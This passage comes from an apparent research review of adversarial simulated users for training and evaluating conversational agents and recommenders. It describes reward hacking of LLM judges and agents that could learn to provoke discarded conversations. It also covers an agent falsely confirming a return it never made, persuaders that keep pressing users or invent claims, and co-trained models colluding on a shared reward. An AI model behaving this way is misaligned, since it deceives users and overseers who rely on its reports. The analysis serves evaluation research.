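Simulated users make such mistakes even without adversarial training. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, split each goal into parts, such as booking a flight or asking for an aisle seat, and found failure rates of 10% to 40%. The simulators mixed up parts of the goal, contradicted their instructions, or ended the conversation too early. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), however, annotators found that only 4 of 194 conversations contained a user error that could prevent even a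 correct agent from succeeding.

The agent can also talk the user out of the goal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, tested simulated users on 220 examples in which the agent applied one of 11 kinds of pressure, including false urgency. On their measure of susceptibility, where lower is better, the model Qwen3-8B scored 86.4 when it replied directly and 31.4 when it reasoned first. An agent rewarded for making sales could increase its reward by exploiting this susceptibility, which a user that keeps to its goal can help prevent.

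Researchers disagree about how much of the goal has to stay fixed. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) counts it as goal drift if a user is told to try Thursday after a Wednesday booking fails but tries Friday instead. Such a strict rule is easy to check, but it excludes customers who do things in an odd order, and an agent should be able to serve them.

### Difficult customers written by hand

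Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, wrote four kinds of difficult customer, drawing on marketing research and on logs of people chatting with LLMs:

- A customer who asks for unavailable services, such as a window seat when the booking software has no seat selection.
- A customer who digresses into personal interests and complains if the agent ignores them.
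- A customer who gets impatient after a failure or delay, becomes more likely to lose their temper each time, and stays cynical afterwards.
- A customer who writes incomplete messages, either very short ones ("Book train, 2") or ones sent before they are finished.

To keep the goal intact, the system splits it into pieces of information and tracks which ones the simulated user has mentioned. If the user tries to leave early, the system adds the missing pieces to its last message. If the system cuts a message off halfway, it marks the lost information as unsent so the user gives it again later. The system also stops the user from ending the conversation in the same message that tells the agent to go ahead, since the agent would then have no chance to act.

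Shim and colleagues tested five agents on MultiWOZ and τ-bench. The digressing customer lowered success rates the most, by 29.1% on average relative to a cooperative customer. Impatient customers made the agents apologise more. On MultiWOZ, apologies rose from 3% to 25% of Qwen3-30B's messages, using up some of the 30 steps the agent had for each task.

They also trained agents to imitate successful conversations with these users, rather than using reinforcement learning. They trained each version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,308 conversations. The table shows each version's success rate on MultiWOZ.

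| Training conversations | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digressing | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| 40% cooperative, 15% of each difficult kind | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% |
| 40% cooperative, 30% incomplete, 10% of each other kind | 91.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 82.3% |

Practising with difficult customers improved the agent's results with all of them without worsening its results with cooperative ones, so it did not make the agent over-cautious in this test. However, the test used the same four behaviours as the training, so the results don't show how the agent would cope with any others.

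### How StressSim builds a difficult user

StressSim, the system whose search fell short of the worst case on MultiWOZ, looks for difficult behaviour instead of taking it from a list. Sharma and colleagues use it only for testing, so the agent never learns from the conversations. Three components, all running on the small model GPT-5.4 nano, produce each message from the simulated user:

1. The goal tracker splits the user's instructions into sub-goals and labels each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
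2. The turn planner reads the conversation, the tracker's labels and a set of planning instructions. It decides what the user should reveal or ask next, in what tone, with what deliberate mistakes, and whether to end the conversation.
3. The utterance generator turns this plan into a message. It sees neither the goal nor the conversation so far.

The search changes only the planning instructions. They describe tactics, such as correcting the agent once before agreeing, and may not contain facts about the particular task.

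After each conversation, LLM judges apply six tests to decide whether the user was valid. The information coverage test requires the user to have stated or confirmed every item the agent needs. The other five require the user to sound natural, stay consistent, allow the task to progress, avoid excessive repetition, and really try to reach the goal. A user may be frustrated or confused and still pass. The validity indicator C is 1 if the conversation passes all six tests and 0 otherwise.

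The adversary's score for a conversation is

R = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − β(1 − C)

With β = 5, a valid conversation in which the agent completes one of four sub-tasks scores −0.25, while an invalid one in which it completes none scores −5.

For each task, an LLM writes several versions of the planning instructions, and the system tries each in a conversation with the agent. The LLM then reads the best valid versions' scores, validity failures and conversation excerpts, and writes modified versions. After trying these, the system keeps the highest-scoring versions, old or new, for the next round. The search uses 20 conversations per task, spread over four rounds.

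Sharma and colleagues also varied β on MultiWOZ with Kimi K2.6 as the agent. Raising β from 2 to 10 increased the share of conversations valid at the first attempt from 90% to 98%. It also made the adversary milder, and the agent's chance of succeeding four times out of four rose from 0.340 to 0.420.

The direction of the difference makes sense, but the mechanism is unclear. The first term of the score lies between −1 and 0, so whenever β is above 1, every valid conversation scores higher than every invalid one. The published algorithm tries each version once, so β = 2 and β = 10 rank the versions identically. The difference could come from the LLM that writes new versions, since it receives the scores, or from chance.

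### Results on τ-bench

The main measure, pass^4, is this chance of succeeding four times out of four. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from five valid conversations per task, scoring a task 1 if the agent succeeded in all five, 0.2 if it succeeded in four, and 0 otherwise. The table gives pass^4 on 50 retail tasks from τ-bench.

| Model that StressSim optimised the user against | Gemini 3.8 Flash as agent | GPT-5.6 Sol as agent |
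|---|---|---|
| None (standard user) | 0.320 | 0.296 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.184 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.100 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 0.112 |

When StressSim optimised the simulated user against the agent itself, pass^4 fell by 69% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success in a single conversation fell less, from 58.8% to 38.4% for Gemini and from 48.0% to 33.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The single-conversation figures are closer to the average reward V(π, u) in the argument for worst-case training, while pass^4 magnifies any loss of reliability. All the agents ran with little reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use.

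A user that was difficult for GPT-5.4 nano was also fairly difficult for Gemini, but neither of the borrowed users had a measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer training with StressSim would probably have to repeat the search as the agent changed. With 1,000 training tasks, each repetition would take 20,000 conversations, which is a lot but fewer than the 64,000 or more in LOGIGEN's training run.

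The most consistently common tactic was to hold back a detail until a certain stage of the conversation. It appeared in 48% of the optimised instructions for MultiWOZ and 34% of those for τ-bench. The coverage test prevents the user from withholding information altogether, but not from supplying it late.

### The cancelled restaurant booking

In one MultiWOZ conversation, the user books a table for six at the Lucky Star restaurant at noon on Sunday, and the agent, GPT-5.4 nano, gives the user a reference number. The user then needs a train, but asks only, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent takes this as a request to change the restaurant booking, so it cancels the Sunday table and books one for 17:00 on Monday. The agent later books the correct train, but the task has already gone wrong.

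This failure is useful to find because real customers do change the subject without warning, and an agent should ask before cancelling a confirmed booking. The simulated user's behaviour is less convincing after the mistake. When the agent announces the new restaurant time, the user ignores it and asks about trains to London. Most people would notice that they had lost their Sunday lunch booking, and their complaint would give the agent a chance to fix the mistake.

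The other published failures depend less on the user. In one, the agent tells a customer that it has submitted a return, but the log contains no such action. A customer who asked politely could have received the same false confirmation.

### The user who asks for unavailable services

On MultiWOZ, StressSim's search failed to match one hand-written user, the customer who asks for unavailable services. All three agents did worse with this customer than with StressSim's. Kimi K2.6, for example, had a pass^4 of 0.208 with the hand-written customer and 0.384 with StressSim's.

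Sharma and colleagues attribute this to poorer goal preservation, since only 80% of this customer's conversations with one agent and 84% with another were valid at the first attempt. But the gap was largest with Gemini, where 98% were valid at the first attempt, so goal preservation as the judges measure it can't be the whole explanation.

Whether this customer keeps the original goal is debatable. Shim and colleagues' system appends three wishes to the instructions, such as a train with wheelchair access, to be included if the agent can fulfil them. The expected result is still a booking that satisfies only the original instructions. An agent that declines to book because it can't confirm wheelchair access fails the test, even though a traveller who uses a wheelchair might want it to decline.

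A developer who includes this customer in the plausible set should therefore specify what the agent ought to do when it can't meet a wish, and score the agent accordingly. Otherwise, training could teach agents to ignore conditions that their software can't check.

### What happens to invalid conversations

Sharma and colleagues wanted five valid conversations per task, so they discarded any that the judges rejected and tried again, up to 15 times. This is reasonable if the only aim is to avoid blaming the agent for a user's mistakes. StressSim's users were valid on the first attempt at least 90% of the time, so the filter removed relatively few conversations.

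But filters like this also remove natural behaviour. Shim and colleagues regenerated conversations that failed their own goal check, and examined the 37 failures among 1,230 conversations. In 18, the checker had missed something, such as "Wi-Fi" meaning "internet". In the other 19, the user had left out a detail that would have sounded odd to mention, such as a fallback for a flight that turned out to be available. Regenerating these conversations favours users who say everything in their instructions.

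Real people make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 61% of conversations with people on τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. Excluding failures caused by the user or the test environment raises the rate to 75%. If the plausible set contains only users who provide everything correctly, the worst-case guarantee does not cover real customers who make mistakes.

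Discarding invalid conversations could also cause a problem in training. Suppose an agent keeps ignoring an order number, the customer repeats it six times, and the judge rejects the conversation for repetition. The agent caused the failure but receives no penalty. It could even learn to provoke invalid conversations whenever a task is going badly, since they don't count. A developer could avoid this by checking who caused the problem before discarding a conversation.

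### A judge that both guides and certifies

The search uses LLM judges to decide which users to keep, and the final evaluation uses the same kind of judge to count how many are valid. An adversary that learned to satisfy the judge without behaving like a customer would therefore be counted as valid.

Sharma and colleagues checked the judge against two human annotators on 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had accepted. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

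| | Overall validity | Information coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator 1 | 0.679 | 0.343 |
| Judge and annotator 2 | 0.840 | 0.736 |
| The two annotators | 0.839 | 0.525 |

Agreement on information coverage was weak. The accuracy figures imply that the judge found missing information in 13 conversations, while the first annotator agreed in only 3 of these and the second in 8. Neither annotator found missing information that the judge had overlooked. Sharma and colleagues consider excessive strictness the safer error, because a strict judge rejects good conversations instead of admitting bad ones.

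On overall validity, the judge also sometimes erred by accepting invalid conversations. By the same arithmetic, it accepted 51 conversations, of which the first annotator would have rejected 5 and the second 3. If 8% of accepted conversations were invalid and the errors were independent, about a third of tasks would have at least one invalid conversation among their five. If the agent otherwise always completes a task, a single unfair failure lowers that task's pass^4 from 1 to 0.2, so even a small error rate can noticeably affect the score. The annotators also used the judge's own rubric, so the study tested whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, but not whether real customers would pass it.

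Some simulated customers in the published transcripts behave in doubtful ways. One, while choosing a replacement for a broken office chair, writes "chef's knife ready". Another asks about a return label in four consecutive messages, although the agent has already explained that it will arrive by email. These are anecdotes, but the judge is supposed to check for naturalness and repetition, among other things.

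A search also selects for the cases that a judge gets wrong. Suppose 5% of the conversations in a search are invalid but the judge accepts them. A search of 20 conversations then has a 64% chance of including at least one of these. If that conversation also does the most damage, the search keeps the instructions that produced it. The error rate among the conversations that the search selects can therefore be higher than the average error rate in a random sample.

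Evidence from other tasks suggests that this happens in practice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that optimised prompts found keywords that its judge responded to, although nothing had pointed it towards them. Copying the judge's phrasing was easier than doing the task precisely. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports the result as a 100% pass rate on 47 contract-analysis cases, against a clean baseline of 68.1%.

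Goal changes are particularly hard to detect in a single conversation. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users a different but plausible goal and compared their scores with those of unaltered users. Two of the three existing sets of measures they tested missed the change. Their own measure of faithfulness to the original user scored the unaltered conversation higher in 70% of individual pairs, against 50% for guessing. When they averaged it over samples of 100 conversations, the unaltered users scored higher every time. Averages can therefore show that a simulator tends to drift from its goal, but StressSim's search has to accept or reject conversations one by one.

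Using a different model for the final check might help, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that exploitable errors carried over between judges from different model families. A better test would have people read only the accepted conversations in which StressSim made the agent fail. If people rejected these more often than they rejected accepted conversations with the standard user, the search would be exploiting its judge.

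### Tasks without a database to check

StressSim has one safeguard against this kind of exploitation, which is that it judges task completion by the final state of a database. The adversary can't lower that part of the score by sounding unhappy. It has to cause an actual error, for example by getting the agent to book the wrong table or forget the return.

Sharma and colleagues warn that the search could become vulnerable to reward hacking when success is subjective and another model has to judge it. An adversarial user could receive good advice but complain throughout, leading the judge to mark the conversation as a failure. Training on such scores might teach the agent to say whatever the judge rates highly. Both terms of the adversary's score would depend on LLMs, and an error in either could make the user seem useful for training when it isn't.

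Some conversations have no assigned outcome to preserve. When an agent asks for a charitable donation, as in the MASP experiments, a user who refuses throughout hasn't abandoned any goal. Measuring information coverage doesn't help either, since the agent doesn't need an order number. The developer needs another way to decide whether the refusal makes sense, and MASP uses a judge to assess whether the user is behaving rationally.

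## Plausibility as resisting for reasons

Goal preservation doesn't rule out a simulated user who refuses everything when the agent asks for a donation, haggles over a second-hand bicycle or tries to comfort someone. That user's replies don't depend on what the agent does, and neither do the replies of a user who always agrees.

Rational resistance instead requires the simulated user to refuse or concede for reasons that fit what they believe, want and plan at that moment. A user who thinks charities waste money can reject an appeal to pity but still give way when the agent explains where the money goes. This user is hard to persuade, but an agent will do better if it finds out what the objection is.

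### A list of human objections

*RESPER* (2021), which draws on cognitive psychology, identified seven strategies that people use to resist persuasion in recorded conversations. A developer could restrict the adversary to a list like this. *Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does so in GAIA, a method for training persuaders. In its charity task, the adversary may attack the charity's credibility, argue that donating is someone else's responsibility, state a personal preference, ask for information, plead hardship, stall, or flatly refuse. An eighth category covers everything else.

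Each side consists of two models. RoBERTa, a small language model, picks the next strategy, and GPT-3.5 writes a message that carries it out. Both RoBERTa models first learn from recorded conversations which strategies people chose, then play a zero-sum game against each other. In the charity task, the persuader receives 1 for a donation and −1 for a failure, less 0.1 per turn, and the resister receives the opposite. The persuader trains against a pool of resisters of different abilities. To decide when to stop, the system freezes each side in turn, trains the other further, and treats the pair as close to an equilibrium if neither gains more than a small amount ε.

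GAIA's persuader succeeded in 69.3% of price negotiations with an ordinary prompted user. The strongest earlier method, from *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024), reached 65.9% by training the agent with a varied population of prompted users. When Wang, Tian and colleagues trained GAIA against a resister that had no strategy model, its success rate fell to 63.6%, the largest drop from removing any component. But that resister lacked both the list of strategies and the ability to learn, so either absence could explain the drop.

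They also tested the persuaders on "tough" resisters, the ones that best predict the strategies people used in the recordings. In conversations with people making hateful claims, GAIA's success rate was 60.3% with weak resisters and 49.2% with tough ones, and the rates for the two main rival methods fell from about 57% to 44%. Simulated users that resist in a more human way are apparently harder to persuade, even without adversarial training.

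In a human trial, five annotators bargained with each agent, and five others judged from the transcripts whether the agent had succeeded. GAIA succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 54% and 48% for the same two comparison agents. This is useful evidence, though five people can't represent many ways of bargaining.

The theoretical argument is weaker. Wang, Tian and colleagues offer a proof that more diverse resisters raise a lower bound on how much the persuader improves, but they assume that the bound rises with the variety of the resisters, which is nearly the conclusion.

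The list restricts the kinds of objection the resister can make, but the game doesn't require an objection to suit the conversation. A resister that flatly refuses at every turn stays within the list, and its reward goes up if this makes the persuader fail.

### Giving the user a state of mind

MASP, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on requests for charitable donations, bases the user's replies on an explicit state of mind. Three short texts describe what the user believes, wants and intends, and three numbers give the user's receptivity (0 to 1), confidence (0 to 1) and valence, or how positive the user feels (−1 to 1). A user who is ready to donate might believe that the charity is trustworthy, want to help children and intend to give now, with receptivity 1.0, confidence 0.8 and valence 0.5.

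GPT-4o first labelled recorded conversations with such states. Liu and colleagues then trained two estimators, a teacher and a student. The teacher uses the conversation, the task and the user's profile, if there is one. It stays frozen after training, and its estimates determine the rewards. The student learns to match the teacher using only the conversation, and its estimate goes into the agent's prompt.

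In an earlier system, described in *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the agent similarly considered a possible action, predicted the user's response, and used that prediction to choose what to do.

Freezing the teacher prevents it from drifting with the agent during training, but the agent could still find messages that the teacher misreads as progress. In a check of 160 labelled conversation excerpts, human annotators gave GPT-4o's texts average scores of 4.55 to 4.62 out of 5. These scores support the labels the teacher learned from, but the check didn't test the teacher on the unusual conversations that self-play may produce.

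### Measuring progress toward a target

For each task, the researchers wrote a target state z*, such as the ready donor above. Let z₀ be the user's starting state and z_t the teacher's estimate at turn t. Progress is

s_t = (z_t − z₀)ᵀ A (z* − z₀) / (z* − z₀)ᵀ A (z* − z₀)

where A is a matrix of weights. The value is 0 at the start and 1 at the target, and movement at right angles to the line between them doesn't count. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

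Suppose a user starts with receptivity 0.4, confidence 0.4 and valence 0. The gaps to the target are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 0.77. If one exchange raises receptivity to 0.6 and valence to 0.1, the numerator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17, and progress is 0.17/0.77, or about 0.22.

This example leaves out the three texts. MASP converts each text into a vector of length 1 with d entries, and A divides the texts' contribution by 3d. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, d is 2,560. Even if the vectors for the user's belief, desire and intention were exactly opposite to the target's, they would add only 12/7,680, or about 0.0016, to the 0.77. So if the code follows the published formula, progress depends almost entirely on the three numbers. The texts still matter elsewhere because they appear in the user's and the judge's prompts.

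### What each side earns

At each turn of the charity task, the rewards are

agent: Δs − 0.25 · ‖ẑ − z‖²

user: −Δs + 0.5 · q

Here Δs is the progress made in that turn, ẑ is the student's estimate, and ‖ẑ − z‖² is its squared error, weighted by A. An LLM judges whether the user's reply was rational, and the score q is 1 for yes, −1 for no, and 0 if the program can't read the LLM's answer.

In the example, conceding 0.22 for a good reason earns the user −0.22 + 0.5 = 0.28. Refusing earns 0.5 if the judge accepts the refusal and −0.5 if it doesn't. An unreasonable refusal that the judge rejects beats a reasonable concession only if the concession would have covered more than the distance to the target. At these weights the judge's verdict affects the reward more than resistance does, so the user shouldn't learn to refuse everything unless the judge accepts unreasonable refusals.

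The user also receives a rationality score each turn. If training conversations end once the user agrees, as the test conversations do, a user who agrees after three exchanges can receive at most 1.5 for rationality before discounting, while one who resists reasonably for all eight can receive 4. This gives the user a second incentive to hold out, and it probably favours objections that take a long time to settle.

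A KL penalty also discourages both models from departing from versions of themselves that imitate recorded conversations. The two models train in alternation, as in RARL. After each round, MASP retrains the student on the new conversations, mixed with recorded ones so that it doesn't forget how people talk. The charity run for the 4-billion-parameter model had 100 rounds of 80 conversations.

### A user who supplies their own reasons

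The judge's instructions define a rational user as one who changes their mind when the agent gives "a concrete and honest reason" and resists when it doesn't. The published prompt contains the task, the user's estimated state and the latest exchange. None of these would show whether the agent's claims are true, so an invented statistic about the charity could pass as an honest reason.

The estimated state is also a weak check on the adversary. MASP draws the user's starting state from recorded conversations, but the teacher re-estimates it as the conversation goes on. If the user says, "I've never trusted big charities", the teacher will probably infer distrust, and the next refusal will fit that state. An adversarial user could answer each good argument with a new grievance and still seem rational.

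The judge tests whether a refusal is consistent with the user's beliefs, but not where those beliefs came from. A stricter version would fix the user's beliefs, and what would change them, before the conversation. This would resemble goal preservation, with a fixed set of objections in place of a fixed booking. Some users would still be impossible to persuade, since a person who can't afford to donate has a good reason to keep refusing.

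### Counting only rational successes

Liu and colleagues also use the judge to measure results. If the agent first succeeds at turn τ, they average the judge's scores up to that point:

q̄ = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_τ) / τ

The rationality-constrained success rate is the share of all conversations that succeed within eight exchanges and have a q̄ of at least 0.70. It excludes successes in which the user simply gave in.

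Under this threshold, a success within six exchanges doesn't count if even one reply is irrational, because one irrational reply in six lowers the average to 0.67. The agent's conversations lasted between four and five exchanges on average. If the judge wrongly judged 5% of rational replies to be irrational, about 19% of valid four-exchange successes would not count.

On 425 user replies, the judge agreed with human labels 91.8% of the time (κ = 0.801). That is good agreement, but the annotators also saw the estimated state and checked whether each reply fitted it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a real person would have been in that state.

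### Results on four kinds of conversation

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model with the harder of two simulated users. "Supervised" is an agent trained only to imitate recorded conversations. "Planner only" adds hand-designed guidance about when to take each action, but no self-play. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the rationality-constrained rate.

| Task | MASP | Planner only | Supervised |
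|---|---|---|---|
| Charity persuasion | 78.8% / 56.6% | 61.6% / 38.4% | 57.6% / 45.5% |
| Emotional support | 100% / 96.4% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 39.0% / 33.3% |
| Price bargaining | 62.1% / 25.9% | 31.5% / 9.1% | 55.8% / 23.4% |
| Empathetic conversation | 7.2% / 4.8% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 2.2% / 1.3% |

MASP has the highest figure in every cell, but the tasks aren't equally informative. In emotional support, a conversation counts as a success if the user feels somewhat better, and the planner alone reaches 98%. In empathetic conversation, success requires the judge to rule that the user's distress is resolved, which is rare with any method. With a smaller MASP agent, all 195 support conversations counted as successes, but the judge considered the problem solved in only one.

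In charity persuasion, MASP leads the supervised agent by 21.2 points on plain success (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 33.3) and by 11.1 points on rationality-constrained success (−2.0 to 24.2). The second interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that MASP wins more donations for good reasons than simple imitation does.

The counts explain why the two measures differ. MASP's agent succeeded in 78 of 99 conversations, and 22 of those successes failed the rationality test. The supervised agent succeeded in 57, and 12 of those failed. A larger share of MASP's successes than of the supervised agent's therefore came from users who behaved irrationally, although MASP trains for rational resistance.

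Of the 21 conversations in which MASP's agent failed, Liu and colleagues found repeated pressure in 10 and users citing money problems in 8. Sometimes the agent kept asking after the user had clearly refused for financial reasons. The agent gets no reward for accepting a reasonable refusal, which raises the worry that such training produces more forceful persuaders.

### How much did the adversary contribute?

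For the charity task, the full system includes a two-part scaffold that guides the agent during testing. One part establishes the subject and draws out the user's attitude before the agent asks for money, and the other prompts the agent to close. Removing parts of the system roughly separates the scaffold's effect from that of self-play.

| Version | Success, imitation user | Success, adversarial user | Rational success, adversarial user |
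|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agent | 61.6% | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Scaffold without self-play | 67.7% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Self-play without scaffold | 60.6% | 62.6% | 39.4% |
| Both | 85.9% | 78.8% | 56.6% |

Without the scaffold, the self-trained agent does about as well as the supervised one. It succeeds in one fewer conversation out of 99 with the imitation user and five more with the adversary, but has six fewer rational successes with the adversary. The large gain appears only when the scaffold and self-play are combined. Perhaps self-play taught the agent to use the scaffold's openings and closing requests well. These results are not evidence that the adversary taught the agent a robust way to persuade people without the scaffold.

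The difference between the last row and the scaffold alone also doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because self-play both trains the agent by reinforcement and lets its opponent adapt. Separating these effects would require training an agent with the same rewards and scaffold against a frozen user, a test Liu and colleagues don't report. They also ran the supervised agent at temperature 0.75 and MASP at 0.3, so some of the gap between those two could come from more consistent wording.

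Each result comes from a single training run. The confidence intervals reflect the choice of test conversations and don't show how much the outcome would change if the training were repeated.

### A seller who became easier to bargain with

In the bargaining task, the agent is the buyer and the simulated user is the seller. The seller trained against the agent was easier to bargain with than the one that only imitated people. MASP's buyer succeeded in 68.9% of negotiations with the adversarially trained seller and 62.1% with the imitating seller. The supervised buyer also did better with the adversarially trained seller (64.6% against 55.8%), so the MASP buyer's practice with that seller doesn't fully explain the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore label the imitating seller as the hard user for this task.

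The rewards may explain this. The adversarial seller is rewarded for keeping the teacher's estimate away from the target, and that estimate depends mostly on receptivity, confidence and valence, and not at all on price. A seller could learn to sound unconvinced and unhappy while accepting a low offer. This would be a simulator loophole in reverse, with the simulated user exploiting a flaw in how the agent's progress is measured.

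The seller was also not rewarded for being rational. The weight on the judge's score was 0.5 for charity persuasion and zero for the other three tasks, where only the KL penalty kept the adversary's behaviour plausible. Only the charity results therefore test rational resistance as a limit on the adversary. With the adversarially trained seller, 7.3% of negotiations were both successful and rational by the judge's standard, or about one in nine of the successful ones.

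GAIA avoids this problem by basing both players' rewards on the price. But it has no protection against senseless refusals, which MASP's charity task uses a judge to guard against. A bargaining system would probably need both price-based rewards and a judge.

### Training a customer for realism

*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that MASP lacks. Its agent phones people who have shown interest in a car and asks for permission to add them on WeChat, a messaging app. The customer model also learns, but it is rewarded for realistic behaviour and rational decisions, not for the agent's failure, so it isn't strictly an adversarial user. The method tests whether a user that keeps changing is useful in itself.

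The researchers tested the finished agents on 500 customer profiles played by GPT-5.5, which had no part in the training. Each agent called every customer three times. The table shows the share of customers who agreed at least once. The last column shows the average success rate per call, calculated from the published rates for at least one, two and three successes. All the agents have 9 billion parameters.

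| Training | At least one success in three calls | Average success per call |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed imitation customer | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, three fixed LLM customers | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro customer | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| IB-RL | 89.6% | 58.9% |

IB-RL gains 29 points in success per call over the supervised agent. Reinforcement learning with one well-chosen fixed customer accounts for 23 of them, and the changing customer adds the other six. If MASP's gains divide in a similar way, most of them would come from reinforcement learning and the scaffold. The changing customer mattered more with 4-billion-parameter agents, where the best fixed customer gave 15.1% success per call and IB-RL gave 22.9%.

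The poor result with three fixed customers is surprising because researchers often recommend variety. Wang, Cai and colleagues suspect that learning from one customer interfered with learning from the others. The result comes from a single run, so it may reflect this mixture of models more than the effect of variety in general.

### The loophole as a covariance

Wang, Cai and colleagues also derive a formula for the excess, the gap between an agent's reward in training and its reward with the users it meets later. Let R be the agent's reward in a training conversation, and let w be the probability of that conversation with the later users divided by its probability with the training user. Then

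excess = Cov(R, 1 − w)

The covariance is positive when the agent gets the most reward in conversations that the later users would rarely produce. The formula holds as long as the training user could say anything the later users might say, even if only rarely.

Suppose the simulated customer reveals a secret fallback in half of its conversations, and the agent earns 1 when this happens and 0.4 otherwise. Real customers reveal it 10% of the time. The agent then earns 0.70 on average in training and 0.46 with people. The value of w is 0.2 when the customer reveals the fallback and 1.8 otherwise, and the covariance has a magnitude of 0.24, equal to the gap between the two averages. A developer can't learn from the formula how people behave, but can use it to choose which conversations to check with them first.

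The gap can be measured in a second task, where two players divide books, hats and balls. Each knows only what the items are worth to themselves, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent trained with a fixed copy of Qwen-3.5-9B reached agreement with it 89.7% of the time, but only 79.4% of the time with GLM-5.2 and 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent trained with DeepSeek showed no such loss with GLM-5.2 (86.4% with DeepSeek, 88.4% with GLM-5.2), so a fixed partner doesn't always leave a large loophole.

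IB-RL's two players reached agreement with each other 97.4% of the time and with either outside model at least 92.7% of the time. When each played a copy of itself, agreement dropped to about 71%. The players had evidently learned some skills that carry over to other partners and some habits that suit only their training partner.

### When the two models help each other

Training two models together can also produce cooperation that has nothing to do with the task. When Wang, Cai and colleagues gave the sales agent and the customer one shared reward, the models learned patterns that raised the reward without making real sales. Success in at least one of three calls dropped from 89.6% to 38.0%. Giving each model its own reward, and judging its results against its own average, prevented this.

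To keep training stable, IB-RL also has each model sometimes play older versions of the other, and it updates the customer half as often as the agent and in much smaller steps. Without these measures, the agent's reward collapsed after about 25 iterations and its messages turned into repetitive templates.

Two annotators checked 200 calls and each agreed with the recorded outcome on 92% of them, so the simulated customers' consent was usually clear from what they said. It is less certain that the agent had given them good reasons, because the 4-billion-parameter IB-RL agent made claims that conflicted with the information it was given in 28.6% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the agent trained with a fixed imitation customer.

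The test customer reacts according to written rules. False urgency lowers its trust by 0.15, another request after a clear refusal lowers its willingness by 0.12, and concrete content raises its willingness by 0.08. But the customer can't look up a car's mileage, so a made-up figure may count as concrete content and lead it to agree, even if it follows the rules perfectly.

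## Adversarial users for recommender systems

A recommender system chooses the items people see in a video app or online shop. It has to learn from their behavior, such as whether they click, how long they watch, and whether they come back. These users rarely explain their reactions, whereas a person who refuses to donate can say why, and a judge can check whether the reason makes sense.

The formulation used for conversation applies to recommendation with few changes. The state is the system's information about the user, including recent items and reactions. The action is the next item or page of items, and the developer computes the reward from the user's behavior. *RecoMind* (2025) trains a recommender this way on simulated feedback, with hundreds of millions of items to choose from and sessions that end when the user exits. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement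 in Recommender Systems* (2019) also simulates how soon the user returns.

In that simulator, the user's reactions depend on how varied the recommendations are, because earlier work assumed that people like variety. A recommender trained with it would learn to offer variety whether or not real people want it. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns of the simulator loophole, which it calls "training on simulator artifacts".

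### Moves without words

When an adversarial user can only click, watch or leave, each of its actions is one that real users often take. It can't write nonsense, so only its pattern of actions can be implausible. For example, closing the app after one item is ordinary, but it would be unusual for someone to return every day for a month and do the same thing each time.

The adversary's best attack is also to leave at once, because the reward depends on the user's behaviour rather than a database. If the developer lets the adversary choose each move freely, the first round will probably produce a user no recommender can satisfy. Requiring the adversary to preserve the user's goal doesn't help much, because people who open a video app often have no particular outcome in mind. Conversational recommenders are a partial exception. *SimRec* (2026) gives its simulated user a current need but not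 the target item, because a simulator that knows the target tends to leak it. This user responds to each recommendation by saying what the item lacks, so it is cooperative rather than adversarial.

Users' tastes also change in response to what the system shows them. *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone with no interest in Taylor Swift who happens to hear one of her songs, comes to like others, and eventually tires of them. A recommender can therefore earn reward by changing users' tastes as well as by satisfying them. If simulated tastes change too quickly or too slowly, the agent can exploit the cumulative effect even when each simulated reaction looks reasonable.

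### Three numbers for the adversary to choose

A safer design fixes the form of the user's behaviour and lets the adversary set only a few parameters. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) uses one parameter, the user's adherence to the system's advice, which the adversary picks from an interval. The paper proves that the most pessimistic value is the worst case for every policy, so a developer can train with that one simulated user. The same value applies in every state, so this user also behaves consistently, whereas the user in a robust Markov decision process can change character from one reply to the next.

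A worst-case user for a recommender needs at least three parameters: choice noise, boredom and the speed of preference drift.

For choice noise, Chen and colleagues use a standard formula from economics. If item i would give the user a reward of r_i, and clicking nothing gives 0, the probability of clicking item i is

exp(ηr_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(ηr_j))

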